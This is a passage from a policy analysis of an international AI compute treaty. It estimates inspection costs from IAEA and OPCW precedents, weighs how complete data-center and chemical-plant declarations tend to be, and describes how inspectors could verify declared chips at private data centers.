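€139,000 is probably too high an estimate for an AI site, because the IAEA has to measure nuclear material as well as count it. In 2024 it collected 582 samples of nuclear material for accounting and 633 environmental samples, such as dust that might contain traces of undeclared work. It had 1,170 systems for measuring material without taking a sample, and it relies on its own laboratories and 26 others. It also has to check equipment returning from the field for radioactivity. An inspector checking serial numbers would need little of this.

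Most sites in the lower rows would also be small. Two inspectors could probably check a room with three servers in a morning, and an inspectorate could visit a random sample of such rooms each year. The €14 billion in the last row is therefore the cost of inspecting every university department with an AI server as if it were an average nuclear site, which no sensible treaty would require.

The average is probably too low for the largest sites. The IAEA carries out 2.3 verifications a year per entry on its list, which together take about ten days. That may be enough for spent fuel under seal, but the draft treaty's register is renewed every 90 days. Visiting a site after each renewal would cost four times €61,000, or €243,000 a year. A treaty that also limited what the chips did would need some way to monitor them between visits. Keeping one inspector at a site every day of the year would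 cost €4.9 million at the IAEA's daily rate, or €146 million for 30 sites. Resident inspectors would cost less, because the daily rate includes so much work at headquarters, but the total would still be many times the €4 million in the table.

A yearly average also understates the cost of equipment, because a new inspectorate would have to buy much of it at the start. The IAEA's safeguards equipment register lists about 55,600 items, which cost over €259 million, more than the agency spends on verification in a year. The agency expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing its equipment and other assets will cost more than it has historically received for the purpose.

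Paperwork would also grow. If 100,000 sites each filed four registers a year, the treaty body would receive 400,000 a year, or about 1,100 a day. National authorities could combine the registers into one file per country, and software could do most of the checking. Someone would still have to follow up errors, and first-time filers with one server would probably make many.

### The price of inspection and the price of a data center

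All of these sums except the last are small compared with the industry's costs. A year of inspections at all 250 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost less than 4% of the $1.1 billion that building one 100-megawatt data center, without its chips, costs on JLL's average. Even the €1.6 billion for 11,600 sites is about 0.2% of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI expects the world to spend on AI chips and data centers in 2026.

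Inspection would cost far more relative to hardware at a small site. The hardware for a cluster at the draft treaty's threshold cost about $500,000 in 2025, and an inspection budget of €139,000 a year would be more than a quarter of that. At the same price per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would have about $3 billion of hardware, and the same budget would be about one twenty-thousandth of that. If a government charged owners for inspections, a flat fee would be trivial for Google but might persuade a university to give up its servers. A charge per chip would avoid putting that burden on small sites.

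### How the IAEA has held down inspection effort

In 1985 a group of the largest contributors to the United Nations called for the IAEA's budget to rise only as fast as prices. The IAEA has since had a few larger increases, for example after the Chernobyl accident. The amount of nuclear material has kept growing, and states have agreed to much wider inspections. The IAEA has coped mainly by spending less time on the places it has most reason to be confident about.

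The clearest example is integrated safeguards, which apply to states that have an Additional Protocol and for which the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, having found no sign of undeclared material. If a country has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, someone who stole spent fuel there would need a long time to turn it into a weapon. The IAEA can therefore take up to a year, instead of three months, to detect the theft of spent fuel from a power reactor, and inspect annually instead of quarterly. The first states came under integrated safeguards in 2001, and 71 were under them by the end of 2024.

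The IAEA measures inspection effort in person-days, each of which is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. In the records from 1980 to 2022, each further state under integrated safeguards is associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year, after allowing for the number of plants, the amount of material and several other factors. Each further state with an Additional Protocol is associated with an increase of about the same size. This fits how the system works, because the IAEA usually has to inspect a country more intensively for several years before it can reach the conclusion that permits fewer inspections.

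The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but the figure of 176 can't be taken literally. Across 71 states, it would mean a saving of 12,500 person-days a year, nearly as many days as the IAEA spent in the field in 2024. Eighteen of those states have so little nuclear activity that they hold a small quantities protocol, and the IAEA could hardly have saved 176 days in each of them. The number of states with an Additional Protocol and the number under integrated safeguards also rose together for two decades, which makes their effects hard to separate. A 2004 estimate put the saving lower, at about 5% of all person-days, and 20% at reactors and at plants that make low-enriched fuel.

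Remote monitoring has a less certain effect. In 1998 the IAEA began having cameras and radiation detectors send their data to its offices, so that inspectors no longer had to collect it. It was monitoring 137 facilities this way by 2018 and 167 by 2024. The IAEA estimated that the method saved about 277 person-days in 2010. Yet in the long-run records, more data streams are associated with slightly more person-days. Inspectors may have used the time they saved for other checks, in which case remote monitoring has improved inspections without reducing the person-days they take.

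The IAEA has also changed how it plans inspections. Its refined method for estimating how quickly a state could obtain weapons material groups the possible routes by whether they would take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. Short routes and those that involve sensitive material get more inspection. When the IAEA applied the latest version of this method, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all the states concerned. The IAEA acknowledges that inspections had to stay within existing resources, so the budget evidently helped shape the plans.

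Some newer savings come from software. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized automated analysis of camera images at seven facilities in Canada, which substantially cuts the hours inspectors spend reviewing recordings. A chip inspectorate could use such tools from the start. It could also plan visits by risk, going more often to a site that could train a large model in a month than to one that would need ten years.

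An AI inspectorate would have more trouble copying integrated safeguards. The savings come after years of intensive checking, so the early budgets would have to be the largest. They also depend on a finding that a state has hidden nothing, which the IAEA has never made for the United States or China. The longer interval between inspections suits spent fuel, which changes slowly, but at present growth rates a country could more than double its compute between annual inspections.

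### Small budgets can still run short

For 2026 and 2027, the IAEA proposed a budget that would keep up with prices, but its member states agreed on zero nominal growth, which means the same number of euros as before. The whole organization will therefore get €51.0 million less over the two years than it proposed. If verification bore its share, it would lose about €20 million, which is roughly 5% of what it would have received under the proposed budget and about what the world spends on AI chips and data centers in 12 minutes.

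Voluntary contributions can't easily replace the missing money. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* explains that inspections and other core work depend on the regular budget, while improvements increasingly depend on voluntary contributions. A donor may pay for a new kind of camera but not for the inspector who visits the plant. Contributions also vary from year to year, so it is risky to rely on them to hire permanent staff.

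Even an approved budget is of little use if governments don't pay. In a June statement to the IAEA's board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the European Union expressed deep concern at the director general's warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the member states had not yet paid their contributions for the year, including some of the largest contributors. The IAEA was still working in November, when it opened a safeguards symposium in Vienna, but an inspectorate can't plan very far ahead if it may run out of cash in ten weeks.

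A treaty on compute would be more exposed to this danger. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) starts from the shares that countries pay to the United Nations. The United States, the largest contributor, has a base rate of 25%. China pays about a fifth of the United Nations budget, which converts to a base rate of about 19%. If a compute treaty used the same scale, the two countries with the most at stake in the inspections would provide about 44% of the money, and either could cripple the inspectorate by paying late. Advance payment into a reserve fund would give some protection. An inspectorate for the 250 largest sites would cost perhaps €35 million to €70 million a year, so a two-year reserve would be affordable.

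The reserve would also help the inspectorate respond to unexpected events, which it could otherwise do only by cutting back other work. After the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the IAEA set up an office of over 250 people to verify it. Most of them came from other parts of the safeguards department, which did not permanently replace them. In 2021, pandemic rules forced inspectors to spend 2,136 extra days in quarantine, equal to more than 14% of the days in the field that year.

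### What companies would spend

The IAEA's accounts don't include the expenses of the governments and companies that keep the records, fill in the forms and escort the inspectors. For AI compute, private companies would bear most of these expenses.

American companies already do some of this reporting under the Additional Protocol. A private firm that makes certain nuclear equipment reports to the Commerce Department, which passes the information on for the national declaration. Chemical manufacturers have a similar duty under the chemical weapons treaty. A firm whose nuclear activities haven't changed since its last report can file a short notice saying so, which keeps the burden low for a factory that makes the same products every year. A similar notice for AI compute would rarely help a hyperscaler that adds chips every month, but a university department with three servers could use it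 nearly every time.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, had a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to have to report and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or two weeks of one person's time every quarter. At $100 an hour, that would cost each company about $33,000 a year.

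The bureau's 15 companies are close to the ten or fifteen chip owners that a treaty limited to the largest sites might involve today, but the bureau's proposal covered only American companies, in 2024, and included AI developers that rented their chips. Its questions also differed from those in the draft treaty. The bureau wanted to know how companies protected their models from theft and how the models had performed in safety tests, and it did not ask for a list of serial numbers. A company that already tracks its chips by serial number could probably produce that list faster than it could answer questions about security.

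The proposal never took effect. It was meant to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. There is therefore no record of how many companies would have filed or how long the reports would have taken.

A low threshold would spread the work over many more companies. If each of 100,000 sites spent ten hours on every quarterly register, the total would be 4 million hours a year, the work of about 2,000 full-time employees. At $100 an hour, this would cost $400 million a year, or $4,000 per site. For a site with a single $500,000 cluster, that is less than 1% of the price of the hardware. Ten hours is a guess, and the first report would take longer, but declaring would be much cheaper than inspecting.

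If an inspection required a data center to stop its chips, the owner would lose the income from them. This could be a company's largest expense, and none of these estimates include it. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100, stopping 100,000 chips for one hour would cost $200,000, which is more than the IAEA spends on an average site in a year. Stopping them for a day would cost $4.8 million. Companies would oppose such a rule much more strongly than a quarterly form, so inspectors at large sites would need methods that leave the chips running, or would have to work while the operator had machines off for maintenance.

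## How complete are declarations when thousands of private firms must file them?

Evidence on whether private firms would declare AI chips has to come from other fields. Governments have declared private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and data center operators in the European Union have had to report since 2024. Nuclear companies in the EU have reported directly to an authority above their own governments for more than sixty years.

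### Four classes of chemical plant

Many ordinary chemicals can also be used in weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each of its 193 member states to declare the plants that handle them in quantity. Firms report to a national authority, and the state files the declaration with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 has nerve and blister agents, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry doesn't make them in large amounts. Industry does make Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but might be able to. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex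 on Implementation and Verification* sets the threshold for this class at 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes for plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which many chemical weapons also contain.

The table uses figures from the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The last column divides the number of sites open to inspection by the number inspected that year.

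| Class | Declared sites | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| **Total** | **5,502** | **5,072** | **200** | **25 years** |

The "other" plants make up 84% of the list and are the closest parallel to data centers. They are mostly ordinary businesses that make nothing forbidden, and are listed because of what their equipment could do. By the rough formula used earlier for AI sites, a compute treaty with a threshold of 380 H100-equivalents (19 servers with eight B300 chips each) would cover about 5,500 sites. A treaty body can evidently keep a list of that length, and can do so cheaply if it seldom visits the sites. The OPCW's verification budget for 2026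 is about €33 million, or €6,000 per declared site.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, some declared sites are exempt from inspection. According to *Thresholds*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold, so only half of the Schedule 2 sites can be inspected. A compute treaty could also set a higher threshold for inspection. If states declared every site above 1,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors visited only those above 10,000, roughly 2,000 sites would be declared and 250 inspected.

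The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 plants and "other" plants at random, with lower odds for a site that has already had an inspection of any kind. It considers risk when choosing Schedule 2 plants. Each year, the treaty lets inspectors visit no more Schedule 3 and "other" plants in one country than three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. In a country with 1,000 such plants, that is at most 2% a year. The same cap in a compute treaty would let inspectors visit the smallest share of sites in the countries with the most data centers.

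Inspections fell from 241 a year before the pandemic to about 80 in 2020 and 2021. The OPCW (2025) budget decision provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 again in 2027.

### Late, missing and mistaken chemical declarations

A state must declare each year's activities within 90 days of the end of that year. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 states with something to declare had filed for 2024 by the end of March 2026, 21 of them late. Belgium was one day late and Kuwait a year late. For 2025, 66 states with something to declare filed on time.

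More governments used to file late. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts 48 late states for 2003 and 47 for 2007. In November 2007 the OPCW's executive council asked governments to file on time, and the staff have since sent reminders and trained officials. The number of late states fell to 8 for 2018 and has ranged from 15 to 28 since. About a fifth of the governments still file late, even with a mature system and steady reminders.

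The states that file late seem to have few plants. China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, all with large chemical industries, filed on time for 2024. Nigeria and Turkmenistan were among those that filed late, and neither reported any plant sites. In the 2024 filing round, nearly 4% of the states with "other" plants failed to update their lists, but they had only 0.5% of the plants, or about 23. Under a compute treaty, the states with most of the chips might likewise have the officials to count them.

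By the end of 2024, eight states that had declared activities for 2022 had filed nothing for 2023, and the OPCW had to ask whether they still had anything to declare. Tonga had not yet made its first declaration. Trade records suggest further gaps. The declarations for 2023 showed 124 states buying or selling Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 states filed at all. At least 22 states therefore appeared only in their trading partners' reports, though many of them may have traded too little to be required to declare.

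Trade is also where the OPCW finds most mistakes, because the seller's government and the buyer's government both report the same shipment. For 2023, their reports covered 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were large enough to declare, and the two governments' reports didn't match for 567 of them (70%). Reports can differ even when no chemicals are missing, because a shipment can leave in December and arrive in January, and governments have different rules for diluted mixtures. Since most honest trade produces mismatches too, a mismatch is useless as a warning that chemicals have gone missing.

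The record is much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, where both governments notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers. These shipments are far fewer, and the treaty requires both governments to give notice before each one. A compute treaty would cover many more transfers than either group of chemicals, so comparing exporters' and importers' lists would work only if both identified the same chips in the same way. Serial numbers would help a great deal because chips, unlike chemicals, cannot be diluted.

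Inspections reveal a different kind of error. In 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the state give more information in its declaration. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Three visits to "other" plants were unnecessary because mistakes in the declarations had made the plants look large enough to inspect. That is about 2% of the visits to such plants. The same rate across the whole list would mean roughly 100 plants with this error, but three cases are too few for a firm estimate.

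All of these checks start from plants that a state has declared, so inspectors can find a plant that shouldn't be on the list but not one that is missing from it. To look for undeclared plants, any member of the treaty can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can stop it. No state has ever asked for one, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. The OPCW therefore has good evidence that chemical declarations are mostly correct but very little evidence on whether they are complete.

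### How Britain collects its chemical reports

Britain's small national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with about 350 organizations a year, including companies and universities, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The Act requires these organizations to provide information and admit inspectors. They file through a secure online database, and Britain met all of its deadlines in 2025.

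The number of organizations reporting large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, a net loss of about three a year. Officials can track these organizations almost by hand, since nearly every firm that files this spring also filed last spring, and they can easily notice when a regular filer is missing. The number of large AI sites is growing, so a compute authority would constantly be looking for firms that had never filed before.

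The smallest declarants are harder to count. Since 2004, Britain has also collected reports from firms that handle listed chemicals below the normal thresholds, with no minimum quantity. There were 285 of these firms in 2006, 193 in 2010 and 289 in 2012. It's unlikely that a third of them stopped handling such chemicals by 2010 and that even more firms started by 2012. Changes in the rules, or in how hard officials looked for firms, probably explain much of the variation. The number of small firms filing reports is therefore a poor guide to how many should file.

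In Britain, nobody may make, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals without a license unless an exemption applies, and 11 organizations received a license in 2025. The authority knows who the license holders are and only has to check that each has reported. For the low-volume chemicals, however, it largely depends on firms realizing that the law applies to them.

### Data centers in the European Union

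The EU has run the largest test of whether data centers comply with reporting rules. Its revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires reports from data centers with a power demand above 500 kilowatts, according to the European Commission. With B300 chips, 500 kilowatts can power roughly 575 H100-equivalents. The earlier formula gives about 3,700 AI sites of that size worldwide, so the EU's threshold applies to data centers about as small as those a fairly strict compute treaty would cover.

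Under the EU scheme, data centre operators must report every year. According to the European Data Centre Association's *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), the reports include descriptive information about the site and indicators of energy use and sustainability. They go to a European database, in some countries through a national one. The first reports were due in September 2024.

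Only about 36% of the expected participants reported in the first round, according to the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*. The foundation knew of no consequences for those that failed to report. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* adds that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data. The technical report on the round, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, examines both the number and the quality of the answers.

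The 36% reporting rate is approximate because it depends on an estimate. Researchers working for the Commission estimated how many data centers should report in each country, and the rate compares the actual reports with that number. If the estimate was a third too high, the true rate was 48%. If every data center that should have reported did so, the estimate was almost three times the true number. The 36% also comes from the first round of reporting, and some firms that hadn't heard of the duty in 2024 may well have filed since.

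From the start, the directive has asked data centers to publish their figures, except for trade and business secrets. The European Commission shows the results in aggregate on a public dashboard. The industry still wants more protection. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called for a careful balance between transparency and business confidentiality in the next stage of the scheme.

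Operators also have reason to be wary because a report can be used against them later. In 2024 the European Data Centre Association warned that reporting might be the first step toward minimum performance standards, and the European Commission has since begun work on such standards. A compute treaty would make this worry stronger, because a company that declares 50,000 chips today gives a future regulator the list it would need to limit their use.

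### Counting data centers in Germany and the United States

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, in force since November 2023, requires data centers of 300 kilowatts or more to enter their details in a national register. Judging how complete the register is requires knowing how many data centers belong in it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) cites the economics ministry's count of more than 3,000 data centers in the country. AIDAQ's *Data centres in Germany* gives 2,000 above 100 kilowatts, including 100 above 5 megawatts.

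If the number of data centers declines smoothly between those two sizes, about 860 exceed 300 kilowatts and 580 exceed the EU's threshold of 500 kilowatts. A register with 600 entries would then be 70% complete for data centers above 300 kilowatts, but would appear only 20% complete if compared with the ministry's total of 3,000. An authority for AI compute would have the same difficulty measuring completeness if its threshold were low.

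*Development of a register for data centres in Germany* (Umweltbundesamt, 2025) describes how Germany prepared its register. The federal environment agency had researchers design a register and a rating system, discuss them with the industry, and test them on selected data centers. The project concentrated on colocation and hosting companies, the fastest-growing part of the industry. A trial like this can show whether companies that have agreed to fill in the form understand it, but not how many others would fail to file it.

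The German Act also sets energy targets for the data centers it covers. In the European Data Centre Association's translation, a data center that opens from July 2026 must reuse at least 10% of its energy, or 20% if it opens from July 2028. It must also keep its total electricity use within a set ratio to the electricity its computers use. An operator that misses these targets would be reporting its own violation. *Wirtschaftsministerium sägt am Energieeffizienz-Gesetz* (Eberhardt and Burtscher, 2026), research for two German campaign groups, describes a draft from the economics ministry that would drastically weaken the Act, and criticizes the ministry for serving the interests of large technology companies. Firms that dislike a reporting duty can thus try to change the law instead of breaking it, and a treaty that needed American and Chinese consent would attract the same kind of lobbying.

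The United States is at an earlier stage. In March the EIA (2026), the government's energy statistics agency, launched three pilot studies of data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each for figures on at least one data center. If every company reported on only one, the EIA would have 196 reports from three regions, fewer than the number of data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, alone (about 250).

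Responses to the EIA's pilot surveys are voluntary. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA (2026) explained that it was running the pilots under a general approval for information requests that doesn't let it compel answers. It also announced for the first time that it planned a mandatory survey, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The United States, which has the most AI compute, therefore began 2026 without a mandatory national count of its data centers or their chips.

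The US government has moved quickly before to get more information about a private industry. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how Congress responded to the energy shortages of the 1970s by creating an agency to collect information from companies that produced and used energy. In 1976, Congress set up the predecessor of the Energy Information Administration (EIA) to develop expertise in analyzing that information. The government had known too little about the industry, and the shortages gave it the political support to demand more information.

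### Nuclear companies that report to Brussels

Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, nuclear companies in the EU answer directly to the European Commission. Anyone who operates a plant that uses nuclear material must describe the plant to the Commission, keep records and send in regular accounts. The duty is the same for a private fuel company and a state-owned utility. The Commission's 2005 rules gave operators 15 days after the end of each month to report changes in their stock. Since states have 30 days to inform the IAEA, the Commission had about two weeks to check the figures and send them on.

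Small holders of nuclear material can report under simpler rules. A laboratory with a few grams of uranium can ask to use simpler forms and to report less often, and the Commission can group many such holders in a country into one accounting area while still knowing who each of them is. A compute treaty with a low threshold could treat a university with three servers the same way and require the full quarterly register only from large sites.

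Under the chemical treaty, a firm may send its figures in on time and still appear late because its government hasn't filed. Under Euratom, companies report directly to the Commission, so one slow ministry can't hold up every company in a country. But this arrangement depends on the Commission's legal power over private firms, which EU states have granted it in treaties. No worldwide body has that power.

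The Commission can also punish a company directly. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a private German fuel company, under administration after enriched uranium had left its plant at Lingen for the United States without appearing properly in the accounts. In 2006 it formally warned the state-owned operator of Sellafield, the British reprocessing site, about its accounting.

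Under Euratom's unusual ownership rules, the most sensitive materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, legally belong to the European Atomic Energy Community, and companies have only the right to use them. In practice, a utility buys and sells its fuel much like any other property. No government is likely to accept international ownership of its companies' chips, and the record outside Euratom suggests that complete reporting doesn't require it.

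### Ignorance, secrecy and concealment

Firms leave things out of declarations for different reasons, which call for different responses. A firm that doesn't know the law applies to it can be informed by letter. One that fears for its trade secrets needs assurance that officials will protect them, and one that is hiding something has to be caught. The available figures rarely distinguish between these three groups.

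There is some evidence that declarants do not always know what they must declare. The OPCW gives tailored help to governments whose officials have trouble identifying declarable activities, and the problem is probably worse among small firms. A chemical company at least knows how many tonnes it makes, but to find out whether it had to file, an organization with AI chips would have to convert several chip models into H100-equivalents and might have to include chips in another building that work on the same job.

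Techzine's account of the EU round suggests that some operators know about the duty to file but lack the figures. This would be less of a problem under a compute treaty if the duty fell on the company running the chips.

The EU's participation rate doesn't show how many of the missing operators stayed away to protect business information. In the chemical system, firms hand over such information in every case, and the system protects it by restricting who may see it. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for firms filling in the forms, tells them to choose the lowest suitable level of confidentiality and to ask for more only if, for example, they are waiting for a patent. It recommends no restriction on information about products sold openly in bulk from plants of known capacity.

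Governments use the same protection. One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to keep its name secret, and the organization's reports still call it "a State Party", although it declared its stock and destroyed it under inspection. A declaration can therefore be kept from the public and still be complete. AI companies might be more reluctant to rely on confidentiality, because a leaked list of a company's chips would reveal its plans for the next year to rivals, while a chemical plant's annual solvent output is seldom useful to competitors.

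The clearest case of deliberate concealment involved a government. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and filed a false declaration of its weapons. The OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that everything declared had been destroyed. Under questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and work on six chemical agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised were still open. The OPCW has concluded that the former government kept trying to mislead it.

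No published figure shows how many chemical companies or data centers deliberately hid from a reporting scheme, and random visits to declared sites couldn't produce one. The evidence covers late, missing and careless filing by firms and governments that mostly had little to gain from deceit. A company training a banned AI model would have much more to gain, so declarations under a compute treaty with the same enforcement would at best be as complete as those under existing schemes.

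### Ownership, numbers or weak penalties

Private ownership explains little of the difference between good and bad records. Private companies run most of the plants on the OPCW's list and nearly all of the data centers in the EU, yet the OPCW's list is in good order, while the EU's was missing most of its expected entries. Euratom has had to discipline both private and state-owned operators, and the most misleading declaration came from a state.

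The number of declarants matters more, but it can't be the main cause either. The EU almost certainly has fewer data centers above 500 kilowatts than the OPCW has chemical sites, since Germany, its largest market, has perhaps 580, yet the EU got the worse response. Among members of the chemical treaty, the countries with the largest industries declare more punctually. A large number of firms makes declarations less complete among small firms, where officials can't recognize every name and firms may not know the rules, as the changing count of small British declarants suggests.

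Weak enforcement is the explanation for incomplete declarations that best fits the evidence. British chemical firms are legally required to file declarations, and an authority writes to them every year. Euratom can take over part of a company. In the EU's first round of data center reporting, failing to report had no visible consequences. Some governments have no law to enforce. Of the 24 states in the United Nations conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, 14 have comprehensive legislation to carry out the chemical treaty, five have partial legislation, and five have none, including two that are not members of the treaty.

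Two things weaken this conclusion. The EU scheme was new, while the chemical one has had nearly three decades to improve and performed poorly in its first decade. The two records also measure different things. The OPCW knows that 99.5% of the "other" plants on its list have an updated entry, but it has no independent estimate of how many plants should be listed. The EU had such an estimate, and participation was low against it. Chemical declarations might also look less complete against an independent estimate. A few more EU rounds should help settle the matter, because if participation stays low after every operator has heard of the duty, ignorance will no longer be a good explanation.

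A poor response also matters less if the firms that fail to file are small. Suppose a compute treaty had a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, every site above 10,000 filed, and only 36% of the others did. By the earlier estimates, about 1,100 of the 2,000 sites would be missing from the register. They would hold around 3.3 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world's AI compute. Officials could find that gap tolerable in the register's first year, but it is more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2, and a country that wanted to hide a large project could spread it over sites of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

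## Can inspectors check a private data center against its declaration?

Inspectors could find out in a few days whether the declared chips are in the building. Finding out what those chips did last month would be much harder, because the operator controls most of the records.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that countries report their AI data centers and count the chips in them, and that inspectors then check that a random sample of those chips is there. They consider this feasible with existing technology but politically difficult, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

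### A visit to a site with 10,000 chips

Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, with eight chips per server and four servers per rack. The times in the table are assumptions for four inspectors working in pairs, eight hours a day.

| Step | What it can show | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, safety briefing and agreement on a route | Whether the operator cooperates | Half a day |
| Comparison of the building with its declared design | Whether any room or power supply is unaccounted for | Half a day |
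| Count of servers in 313 racks | Whether the declared number is plausible | Most of a day |
| Reading of 230 chips' serial numbers | Whether these are the declared chips | Two and a half days |
| Check of seals, camera recordings and delivery records | Whether chips have come or gone since the last visit | One day |

The visit would take the team about a week, or 20 inspector-days. The average IAEA verification in 2023 took fewer than five days in the field.

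The IAEA can compare a nuclear plant with the design information it received before the plant opened. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't require a floor plan, so a compute treaty would have to add one before inspectors could make the same comparison. Inspectors could then measure the halls and ask to see behind any locked door. They could also check the electricity meter. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts, including cooling, so a reading of 25 megawatts would mean something else in the building was using a lot of power. In a shared building, that could be another tenant.

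An inspector standing in the aisle can count servers but not the chips inside them, and the servers may also be fake. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that smugglers set out thousands of non-working replicas, some with transferred serial number stickers, for a company audit and a US government inspection. Inspectors should therefore choose which servers to check, see them running and have some opened.

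Inspectors can check a random sample instead of opening all 1,250. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes none of the missing ones is about 0.99^n. At n = 230 this falls to 10%, so the sample has a 90% chance of revealing the shortage. If 10% are missing, 22 chips are enough. The required sample hardly depends on the size of the site, so 230 chips would also be enough to detect a 1% shortage at a site with 100,000.

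Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a sample from the register, but not undeclared ones. To find those, they would also have to pick racks at random and check that every chip in them is on the register.

Opening 230 servers would stop up to 1,840 chips. Stopping them all for an hour would cost under $4,000 at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. But stopping one server can interrupt a job running on thousands of chips.

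Software can list every serial number in the building within minutes, but the list would come from the operator's own computers. A stronger test is to send a chip a random number to sign with a secret key stored inside the chip. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against the most capable governments, which might extract it and use it to impersonate the chip from somewhere else.

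### Chips swapped between visits

The IAEA uses numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites these seals as the main precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. The seals suit spent fuel, which can stay in place for years, better than servers, which need repairs. If 5% of the 10,000 chips failed each year, technicians would replace about 125 chips a quarter. Spread at random over 313 racks, those repairs would break the seals on about a third of the racks each quarter, so inspectors could infer very little from a broken seal.

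Cameras at the doors would be more practical than seals on the racks, since chips have to pass through a few exits to leave the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and controls around the site for this purpose. Inspectors could compare the recordings with delivery records and the serial numbers of replaced chips. The cameras would not show whether a technician had moved a server from one tenant's cluster to another's in the same hall, and such a move could change which clusters the state had to declare.

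### What a chip count leaves out

In 2025, the Malaysian government looked into reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia chips in the country to get around American export controls. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there and take them home. An inspector could have confirmed that every chip in those data centers was where the owner had declared it and still not have learned who was using the chips.

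The time between inspections also matters. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, 10,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 28 hours. A company could carry out a forbidden training run the week after an inspection and go back to serving ordinary customers long before the next one.

Inspectors could ask for the chips' activity logs, but Wasil and colleagues list doctoring logs as one way to evade an inspection. The draft treaty would therefore require states to accept continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters are used. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check whether it gives the declared result, or limit the speed of the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to the outside. These chips could still answer users' questions in text, but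 could not exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

Baker and colleagues also consider power sensors and devices that intercept the data passing between chips, both of which engineers could fit to existing hardware. They expect that states could get around such devices until researchers have made substantial progress on them. For now, inspectors under a treaty could check where chips are with much more confidence than what they are being used for.

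### Notice and access under the nuclear rules

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must give the state at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection if the plant holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice for most other plants. It may also make some routine inspections without notice. The Additional Protocol adds "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit other buildings on a nuclear site, and certain places without nuclear material, on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at the site for another inspection, two hours' notice is normally enough.

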